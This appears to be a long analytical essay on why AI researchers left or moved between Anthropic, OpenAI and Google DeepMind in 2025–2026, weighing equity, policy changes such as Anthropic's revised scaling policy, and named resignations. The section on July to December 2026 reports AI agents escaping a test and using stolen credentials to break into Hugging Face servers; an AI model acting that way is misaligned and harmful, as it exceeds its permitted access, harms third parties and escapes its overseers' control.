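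According to IBTimes UK, the filing showed that Anthropic had yet to record $23.7 billion of expense for share awards and expected to do so over an average of about 2.1 years. Staff so have a reason to stay until their awards vest. The filing also describes limits on when staff can sell, but these apply to former employees too, so they give staff much less reason to stay. If share awards are keeping disillusioned people at Anthropic, more of them should leave as their awards vest in 2027 and 2028.

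Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic gives employees special votes on some company matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. A mission-driven employee could therefore value equity partly for the influence gained by pledging it.

### Why people leave DeepMind

Departures from DeepMind are a useful test because the lab's character changed a great deal, but not mainly in relation to safety. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's data in Nolan's 2026 article.

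Anthropic was the most popular destination and Meta was second, but Meta and OpenAI together took more people than Anthropic did. Meta's popularity suggests that safety wasn't the main reason for leaving. Without a count of safety researchers, it's impossible to tell whether those who went to Anthropic cared more about safety than those who went to Meta.

Five current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody in Nolan's account blamed a weakened safety commitment.

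Many of them felt that DeepMind had abandoned its purpose. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and could hold back some generative-AI papers for six months. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's staff losses had grown as the rules tightened.

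Thompson and Bunderson's idea of a broken ideological promise fits this case well, because researchers who had joined to do open science ended up working on commercial secrets. Stern's study suggests that some scientists had been accepting lower pay for the freedom to publish, so losing that freedom would have made DeepMind's salaries less attractive. The Financial Times reported that the new rules made it harder to publish findings that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, which may have affected some safety work too.

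The people who most wanted open-ended research seem more likely to have started companies than to have joined another commercial lab. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence after nearly 13 years at DeepMind. In August 2026, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three senior colleagues. Hurd described research-minded people leaving to start something of their own and taking friends with them.

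Some people did leave DeepMind with safety in mind. 王 reports that Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist, wrote that people at Anthropic cared about the same safety problems as he did and would let him concentrate on them. He described what Anthropic offered and didn't identify a safety commitment that DeepMind had weakened.

DeepMind's non-competes also distort the figures. Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind was enforcing them on some researchers for six to twelve months, on full pay, so a researcher who arrives at Anthropic in June 2026 might have resigned in June 2025. Matching departures to events by arrival date can therefore pick out the wrong events.

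Researchers waiting out a non-compete may also keep listing DeepMind as their employer on LinkedIn, which would inflate its 78% retention rate. But the clauses apply to all rival labs, so they can't explain why someone chose Anthropic over Meta. They also make it harder to leave DeepMind for Anthropic, so the 11 to 1 flow ratio might have been higher without them.

### Prominent moves with no stated safety motive

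Several of the best-known moves of 2026 had no reported connection to safety. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic on 19 May, which 新智元 describes as a return to frontline research after years on his own. He wasn't leaving a competing lab, so his move isn't evidence that a weakened mission pushed him out of one.

A month later, two leading Google researchers left within a day of each other. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, joined Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the work on Gemini, joined OpenAI. Nolan doesn't report either man's reasons. The same problems at Google could have pushed both men out, but they can't explain why the two chose different labs.

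Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic soon afterwards. They may simply have wanted to keep working with him, so the three moves may not show a wider trend towards Anthropic. The AlphaFold2 paper has 29 named authors, only 16 of whom were still at DeepMind by August 2026. DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors during the previous year, and losing the project they had joined for would be reason enough to look for another job.

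Lilian Weng, once OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, moved in the opposite direction to what the safety claim predicts. In July 2026 she left Thinking Machines, saying the role was taking a toll on her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, Axios reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

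Senior people also kept joining Anthropic as the listing approached. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, joined in the week of the listing after about eight months at DeepMind, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site. He said he would help Claude base its knowledge and judgements on rigorous facts. The timing alone doesn't show that he came for the money, since he may have been planning the move for some time.

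None of these people has to explain their decisions publicly, and some may care deeply about safety.

### Amodei's warning about money

By 2026 Amodei was reportedly concerned that some new recruits were joining Anthropic for the money rather than the mission. The original report is one sentence in the Axios article of 3 August, attributed to an unnamed source. Axios gave no quotation, date or number of people.

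Other outlets added details when they repeated the story. 新智元 presented it as an internal warning and put words in quotation marks that Axios hadn't attributed to him. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Just Called His Employees 'A Bunch of Rats'* claimed he had used that phrase about people who left, which doesn't appear in the Axios report either. The wider coverage is therefore no better evidence of what he thinks than the original sentence.

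Axios returned to the subject three weeks later in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which reported that Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. The report again relied on a source familiar with the matter, who may be the same one, so it isn't clearly independent confirmation. Amodei has sounded more confident in public. Fortune quotes him saying that everyone at Anthropic had faith that their colleagues were working "for the right reason".

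The concern is easy to believe because the pay had become so good. The Next Web reports that people online responded by pointing out that Anthropic pays the most. According to 新智元, even junior software engineers there had a median salary of $250,000 plus $125,000 a year in stock options. Even if twenty times as many people joined for the money in 2026 as in 2021, the original staff could still be as sincere as before.

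Anthropic has tried to screen candidates for motive. Mills reports that candidates have a culture interview, in which one candidate was asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Two former employees said the question was new, although anonymous posts suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. Anthropic also doesn't negotiate over pay, so a candidate can't use a rival's offer to get more money.

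A question like this can reveal a candidate's motives only if they answer honestly. One candidate wrote online that they had admitted they'd be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. Others pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. A candidate gives up no money by saying they would accept losing their shares, whereas the biologists in Stern's study were choosing between real salaries. Someone who had practised could give the same answer as someone who would really leave over a broken safety commitment.

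If Amodei is right, recent moves to Anthropic are weaker evidence of a safety motive than early moves were. People who joined in 2021 took a chance on a small company with an unusual purpose. By late 2026, Anthropic was the most valuable AI company, so a recruit could be drawn by both its shares and its reputation for safety, and might not know which mattered more.

Fore reports that in a post on 30 November 2026, Amodei still said that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. At a 2024 event, he said that after about five such messages, the other company gets tired of hearing about it and sets up a team to do the same thing.

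This could help researchers improve a lab without working there. If it succeeds, though, the labs' safety practices become more alike, and a researcher has less reason to choose Anthropic over the others. The recruits' written explanations would also be much better evidence of motive than a count of moves. If companies released the explanations they received, outsiders could see how many mention safety.

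## 2025 to June 2026: who moved when labs loosened their commitments

Comparing each resignation with what the lab had just done can help show whether a weakened commitment drove anyone out, which totals for a whole lab can't. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google and Anthropic each dropped a well-known public promise, and OpenAI closed a team, began showing advertisements and made a deal with the US military. If mission-driven staff move to a rival when their lab's safety mission weakens, some of them should have left within about six months of each change, given it as their reason, and joined a competitor that hadn't done the same thing.

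### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI uses it wouldn't pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the explanation, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that supports national security.

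DeepMind's founders had reportedly asked for a ban on military use when they sold the company to Google in 2014, so some researchers may have seen the pledge as a condition of working there. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union and that at least five people had resigned. Their concerns included the dropped pledge and Google's sales to the Israeli military.

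If both figures are right, about 60 people tried to organise for each one who quit, which suggests that objecting from inside was far more common than leaving. The 300 may have cared just as much as those who quit, since joining a union means giving up much less than resigning. It isn't publicly known where the five went, so they aren't evidence for or against the claim that researchers like them move to rivals.

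Someone determined never to work on military AI would have had to leave the frontier labs altogether, because the obvious rivals were also open to military work. OpenAI had removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Anthropic had been supplying Claude to US defence agencies through the contractor Palantir since November 2024.

### Vallone's move to Anthropic

Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to Anthropic by mid-January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its model policy research team, which worked on how models should behave. In her last year there, she led research on how a chatbot should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. At Anthropic she reports to Jan Leike.

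The Decoder gives no motive for her move, so we can't assume she left for the same reason as Leike. The article mentions his complaint, but that is evidence only about him. Her research had also become a difficult job for reasons unrelated to a weakened commitment. Families were suing over the deaths of people who had used chatbots, and the US Senate had held hearings.

Vallone also left before February, when the closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team became public, ChatGPT started showing ads, and OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon, so she could not have been reacting to those events. As an insider, she may have expected some of them. Still, the simplest explanation is that she took a job under another respected safety researcher, at a lab that was hiring for her kind of work.

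### OpenAI's changes in early 2026

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated mission inside and outside the company. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its seven members. The writer disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, but OpenAI confirmed the reassignments to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*.

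This closure was much smaller than the Superalignment team's. None of the seven is known to have joined a rival because of it. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, stayed on as "chief futurist". He had left by mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), which also lists the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The closure came about six months before Achiam's exit, so it is a weak explanation for his leaving and a weaker one for the exits of people who weren't on his team.

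Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI over advertising is a much clearer case. Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models and on early safety policies, resigned on 9 February 2026, the week the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports the date. She explained her reasons in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

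Hitzig worried that ads based on ChatGPT conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands, since people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden purpose. She didn't object to all ads, because AI is expensive to run. OpenAI had promised to label its ads and keep them from influencing answers. She expected the first ads to follow these rules, but thought ad revenue would create strong incentives to break them later. She believed the same thing had happened to Facebook's privacy promises.

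So Hitzig resigned over a promise that she expected OpenAI to break but that it had not yet broken. She also wrote that the ads confirmed a "slow realisation" that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Her resignation coincided exactly with the ads, but she described a gradual loss of faith, so judging by the dates alone would overstate how much the ads influenced her decision.

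Hitzig's essay is also unusual because it considers the rival. She noted a possible reason to move to Anthropic, which says it will never run ads on Claude, but pointed out that Claude had a small fraction of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and a completely different source of revenue. She added that the best subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. She wanted a way to pay for AI that neither excludes people nor exploits them, and no lab offered one.

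She proposed charging businesses more to subsidise other users, giving an independent board binding power over the use of people's data, or putting the data in a trust or cooperative. These are mostly changes to how companies are governed. The essay identifies her as a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows, and a researcher can probably argue for such changes more freely from a university.

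### The Pentagon agreement

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models, just as talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed over the limits Anthropic wanted on military use. Sam Altman wrote that the department had shown "a deep respect for safety" and asked it to offer the same terms to every AI company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). At a staff meeting, an OpenAI official blamed the breakdown partly on blog posts by Dario Amodei that had upset the department.

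This is the period's best test of the claim about rivals. One lab accepted an agreement that worried some of its staff, while its closest competitor was publicly losing business over the same issue. This corresponds to the row of the worked example in which the home lab's mission weakens, the rival's holds up, and the researcher moves.

Caitlin Kalinowski is the best-known person to resign over OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) describes her as a member of technical staff who worked on robotics and hardware. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human approval "deserved more deliberation than they got", quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026).

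Despite that headline, she was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering, according to a correction The Decoder later added. Other people ran the robotics and consumer hardware divisions. She had joined in November 2024 from Meta, where she built augmented-reality glasses. She clearly acted on principle, but she isn't an example of a safety researcher leaving, or of a researcher who had joined OpenAI for its safety work.

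Her complaint was also narrower than much of the coverage suggested. According to The Next Web (2026), she called it "a governance concern first and foremost" and said the announcement was too important to rush. She expressed respect for Altman, who admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed". They agreed about the rush but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to leave over.

Kalinowski isn't known to have joined Anthropic or another frontier lab, but this may be weak evidence of what she thought of them. She made physical devices, and Anthropic, the most obvious rival, wasn't known for robotics or consumer hardware, so it had no equivalent job for her.

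Max Schwarzer did go to Anthropic. He had led OpenAI's work on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, and he moved in early March, within days of the agreement. He isn't known to have given the agreement as his reason. Despite the timing, he may well have decided to leave before it existed, because a senior job at a competitor usually takes longer than a few days to arrange.

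Schwarzer, a post-training leader, also worked mainly on making models more capable. He is a useful comparison for Vallone, a safety researcher, because both moved from OpenAI to Anthropic within about two months of each other. Neither gave a safety reason, so the safety mission may not have been what attracted them.

### What Anthropic changed in its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, mainly protects against people with modest skills using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The policy said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if a model's capabilities outgrew the safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

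The first version of the promise let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception a lot, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also have to press the US government to regulate.

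Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic recommends the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following" them alone.

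An appendix still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They also apply mostly to a "highly capable" model, currently defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The table compares the old and new policies for a model whose risks Anthropic hasn't contained.

| Situation | Policy before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
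|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay, for as long as the lead lasts |
| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | Pause until safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor presses ahead without equivalent safeguards | Pause, unless Anthropic invokes the exception | No promise to delay |

The third row matters most in practice because several companies are close together and they don't all take the same precautions. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop in that situation or publicly invoke an exception. Under the new one, it can continue but must explain why in a Risk Report, a public assessment it now publishes every three to six months. If the argument for continuing relies heavily on what competitors are doing, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board,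 must both approve the report.

Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals for its safety work. Anthropic will publish its progress toward these goals and intends to avoid lowering them just because it has missed them.

### Anthropic's reasons and GovAI's analysis

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. First, tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials hadn't shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, one company probably couldn't achieve some of the safeguards at the higher levels, including security good enough to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model.

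Anthropic expected that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would take the lead. It admitted that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the opposite finding could have forced Anthropic to stop. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the incentive. He also doubted that a policy like this would make any frontier company slow down much, and expected that a company that paused alone would look alarmist and probably help its competitors raise money and recruit.

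That last prediction is the opposite of the usual claim about safety and talent. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic could have lost more researchers by keeping the pause promise than by dropping it. People who want to study the most capable models may not stay long at a lab that has stopped training them.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning to the world, and doubted that a worrying Risk Report would get the same reaction. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard, and that no other frontier company explained its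 decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

Their remaining worries were practical. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its public reports, and it needs independent review only in narrow circumstances. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

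I think the critics have the stronger argument on the central point. A promise with an exception that Anthropic must invoke publicly restrains it more than no promise would, even if Anthropic would probably have invoked the exception. Version 3.0 therefore weakened a safety commitment, whatever its other merits. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely went further and considered the commitment broken.

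Staff may also have trusted the old promise more than its wording justified. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another, in the LessWrong discussion of the post, said many people had relied on the promise and made career decisions because of it.

Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what, and who had made important plans because of those promises. The commenter named no one who had joined Anthropic because of the pause promise, though a researcher who could show they had done so would be close to an ideal test case.

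### Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked to prevent misuse of the company's models. His last day was 9 February 2026, the same day Hitzig left OpenAI and 15 days before the new policy took effect. Neither is known to have joined another frontier lab.

In the letter he later republished as *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma thanked his colleagues, praised their integrity and said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, where his work had included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He also wrote that the world was in peril from connected crises, including AI, and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said he had seen this in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where people "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

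Journalists read this letter differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* read it as a sign that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and linked that drift to the company's need to raise billions of dollars. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics".

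Landymore's account is closer to what Sharma wrote. Sharma described a persistent difficulty and didn't claim that Anthropic had become worse. He didn't mention the Responsible Scaling Policy or fundraising. But he added in a footnote that he had discussed the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them but couldn't because of confidentiality agreements.

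Sharma's departure date doesn't completely rule out the policy as a cause. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and had discussed it with colleagues, so Sharma, who led a team in a related area, could easily have known about it. But Sharma was proud of his work on internal transparency, and more transparency was one of the new policy's main features. He might have disliked the policy, welcomed it, or been thinking about other things.

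His plans after leaving are clearer. He hoped to write, perhaps study for a poetry degree, and do more coaching and community work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reports that he also planned to return to Britain and "become invisible" for a while. The magazine joked that his shares might have vested. Vesting could have affected when he left, but people don't leave an AI lab for poetry to earn more, so his plans are good evidence of a sincere motive, though not of the kind that leads researchers to a rival lab.

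### Scandinaro's move to OpenAI

In early February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was joining OpenAI as Head of Preparedness, a job concerned with the severe risks of its most powerful models. VKTR's *A world in peril* quotes his explanation that AI was advancing rapidly and brought risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", and that there was a lot of work to do in little time.

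In his statement, he gave a safety reason for the move but did not complain about Anthropic. He announced it about three weeks before version 3.0 took effect, so it would be a mistake to say he left because of that version. Like Sharma, he could have known about the plans, but he gave no sign that they affected him.

The move makes sense if he went where he thought he could do the most good. Anthropic already had many safety researchers, while OpenAI had lost a lot of them since 2024 and was offering someone responsibility for its response to catastrophic risk. A mission-driven researcher who reasons this way will sometimes join the lab with the weaker reputation because it needs them more. Such a move works against the concentration at Anthropic that worried Carlsmith.

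Ambition would also explain his choice, since Head of Preparedness is a more senior position than researcher. He may have wanted both the influence and the promotion. His move shows that safety researchers don't all go to Anthropic, but we can't tell from it which reason mattered most to him.

### Why nobody is known to have left over the new policy

No one is publicly known to have left Anthropic for a rival lab because of version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the promise to pause. This is surprising if staff saw that promise as binding, since its removal was explicit, well publicised and easy to date. The most likely reason is that no rival looked stronger on safety. No competitor was offering an unconditional promise to pause, and by late February OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team and started showing ads. Three days after Anthropic's new policy took effect, OpenAI was in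 the news for its Pentagon deal.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon probably helped too. A researcher upset about the policy on Tuesday could see the company give up government business by Friday over limits on military use. The two issues are different, but people tend to judge an employer's character as a whole, so the dispute may have restored some of the trust lost over the policy.

People could also have left for non-profits or universities, which had made no commitments to drop, so a lack of better rivals doesn't explain why more of them didn't. Part of the reason is that anyone who left Anthropic in the spring gave up unvested shares months before the company's listing. A commenter on Karnofsky's post complained that people were writing at length about the policy without mentioning that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, stood to become billionaires when the company went public.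 Both men do have this conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence for or against their argument.

Some staff must have accepted the reasoning. Karnofsky said a common reaction was to reluctantly find the change reasonable but feel sad about it. He also said that people inside the company had talked a fair amount about whether public goals would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause. Colleagues who spend months debating a change can influence it or get used to it. Outsiders learned of the whole change in one day, and even Williams and Freund, who had no stake in defending Anthropic, viewed it more favourably after studying it.

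It remains possible that people left because of the policy and kept quiet. Anthropic promises in version 3.0 not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, so people who leave should be freer to speak than those who left OpenAI in early 2024. Confidentiality can still limit what they say, as Sharma's footnote shows. People who want to work in the industry again also have a reason not to criticize a former employer.

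A rough calculation suggests that reporters missed most of the people who left Anthropic in the six months after the policy changed. If the company's workforce grew at a constant percentage rate between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it had about 3,000 people at the time of the change. At the 7% yearly departure rate estimated from Zeki's data, perhaps 100 people left over those six months, and reporters named only a few. A handful could have gone to rivals partly because of the policy without anyone outside noticing, although a large protest would have been hard to hide.

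Landymore gives an example of how such reasons stay hidden. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI without public protest, but before leaving he sent colleagues a message accusing the company of turning his team into a propaganda arm. If the message had not leaked, his resignation would have looked like an ordinary job change.

### Which way people moved

The table sets out the six named cases from early 2026 by timing, stated reason and destination.

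| Name | Left | Nearest change at that lab | Which came first | Reason given | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI | February's changes | Her move | None reported | Anthropic |
| Max Schwarzer | OpenAI | Pentagon agreement | The agreement, by days | Not known to have cited the agreement | Anthropic |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Ads in ChatGPT | Same week | The company's ad strategy | Harvard fellowship |
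| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI | Pentagon agreement | The agreement | Too little deliberation | No rival known |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Version 3.0 | His exit, by 15 days | Living by his values | Writing and time away |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic | Version 3.0 | His move, by about three weeks | The urgency of AI risk | OpenAI |

Hitzig and Kalinowski each cited a specific decision by their lab, but neither is known to have joined a rival. Vallone, Schwarzer and Scandinaro did join one, but none of them is known to have blamed a weakened commitment. The press could link their moves to a change at the lab only by timing, and Vallone and Scandinaro moved before the change. So nobody in the table is known to have done what Leike did in 2024, when he criticised his lab's priorities and then took the same work to a competitor.

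People who join a competitor may have the same complaints but keep them private. Their new employer might not want a public quarrel, and criticism of OpenAI from someone starting at Anthropic would look self-serving. Landymore says that resignation letters often advertise the person leaving or the company they are about to join. Hitzig's essay is more persuasive partly because she had no rival product to promote.

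Of the three moves between the labs, two were to Anthropic and one was to OpenAI. Three moves are too few to estimate a ratio, and they are compatible with the much larger imbalance among engineers. If each move had the 8 in 9 chance of being to Anthropic that SignalFire's count implies, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the three was to OpenAI. People moved in both directions, probably still mainly to Anthropic, but the known moves don't match the dates when either lab weakened a commitment.

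## July to December 2026: leaving the industry and objecting from inside

By the summer of 2026, a worried researcher had reason to doubt several labs. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced break-ins by their models about a week apart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* mentions later incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

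Someone at OpenAI who blamed the break-ins on carelessness couldn't escape the problem by joining Anthropic or Google. These months are therefore a reasonable test of the prediction that, when safety declines across the industry, most mission-driven staff stay where they are or leave the frontier labs altogether. The test is imperfect because losing control of a model during testing isn't the same as dropping a safety commitment.

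### People who left

Jacob Coxon, 27, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, having lost faith first in OpenAI and then in Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and from 2026 at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

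Coxon found the more worried colleagues he was looking for at Anthropic, but their worry hadn't made the company slow down, so he had little reason to try a third lab. He also worked on making models more capable, and quitting meant he stopped doing work he had come to think was dangerous. Money is an unlikely motive, because he left about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Neither company immediately answered requests for comment from AFP and the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

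Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google for a similar reason. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he said that his team at Google DeepMind was working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and that he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He also said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues. He objected to his job's role in speeding up AI, and would have had the same objection to a chip team at any other lab.

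Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google to join METR, an independent evaluator. Benton had argued that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, so it was logical for him to join an organisation that examines several of them.

Researchers who join an evaluator can still have some contact with frontier models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR's staff work from its offices for six days to study how its models had behaved, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Dario Amodei said in September that Anthropic would let evaluators such as METR check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Six days in an office is far less access than an employee has. But if labs let evaluators work inside them permanently, researchers will lose one of their best practical reasons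 for choosing a rival lab over an evaluator.

Outside organisations can be hard places to work, too. Several people at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models, went on sick leave because of stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, a summary of a Financial Times report. A former employee said that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture. The summary also describes researchers quitting because of exhaustion as well as doubts about safety, so some resignations that look like protests may partly reflect burnout.

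It's less clear why two senior members of OpenAI's safety staff left. News of Johannes Heidecke's departure came on 10 July, as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice-president of research and safety. He had joined in 2021 and had been head of safety systems since 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) puts the reorganisation before his exit in one sentence and after it in another. He might have objected to safety teams reporting to a research leader, or lost interest in a job the merger had made smaller. He might also have decided to leave before the merger. It isn't clear where he went next.

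David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in late September. He had helped develop the system cards in which the company publishes information about its models. According to Mint, he wrote that month that OpenAI was changing a lot from day to day, but that he didn't know whether it was changing fast enough. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that he then argued in The Atlantic that the company's "unimpeded optimism" had made things dangerous.

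Robinson apparently thought OpenAI was changing, but too slowly for the risks it was taking. A researcher can therefore lose confidence in a lab even if its safety mission hasn't weakened, because the danger is growing faster than the lab's precautions. This loss of confidence has no specific date to compare with the date of a resignation. There is also no obvious rival to join, because similar models are arriving at every lab.

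OpenAI was also losing many senior people who did not work on safety. Mint lists ten others who left during 2026, seven of whom worked in business, products, hardware or general research, including the chief operating officer and the chief marketing officer. Two departures from the safety staff are not unusual in a year with so many senior departures.

### Zarkesh's argument about the safest lab

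Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to do research on training Claude to use computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He quit around late August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), published on 26 November, he explains that he left partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

His argument begins with a belief he considers sincere, that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. This belief fits Amodei's (2026) argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If that's true, and Anthropic makes better choices than others, its staff have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. The belief can then make Anthropic less safe, because staff can use it to justify relaxing a safety principle whenever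 keeping it would put the company behind.

Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company wasn't sure it should do research on making models more capable. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cites two policy changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause. Anthropic also decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't store business customers' data, but then reversed the decision. Zarkesh attributes the reversal to competitive pressure.

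Zarkesh also argues that the better Anthropic's staff think of OpenAI, the harder it is to justify racing against it, so Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Individuals have a similar incentive, because people who see themselves as altruistic find it very uncomfortable to suspect that their work does harm. He says he didn't fully notice his own motivated reasoning until he had left and talked to people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media.

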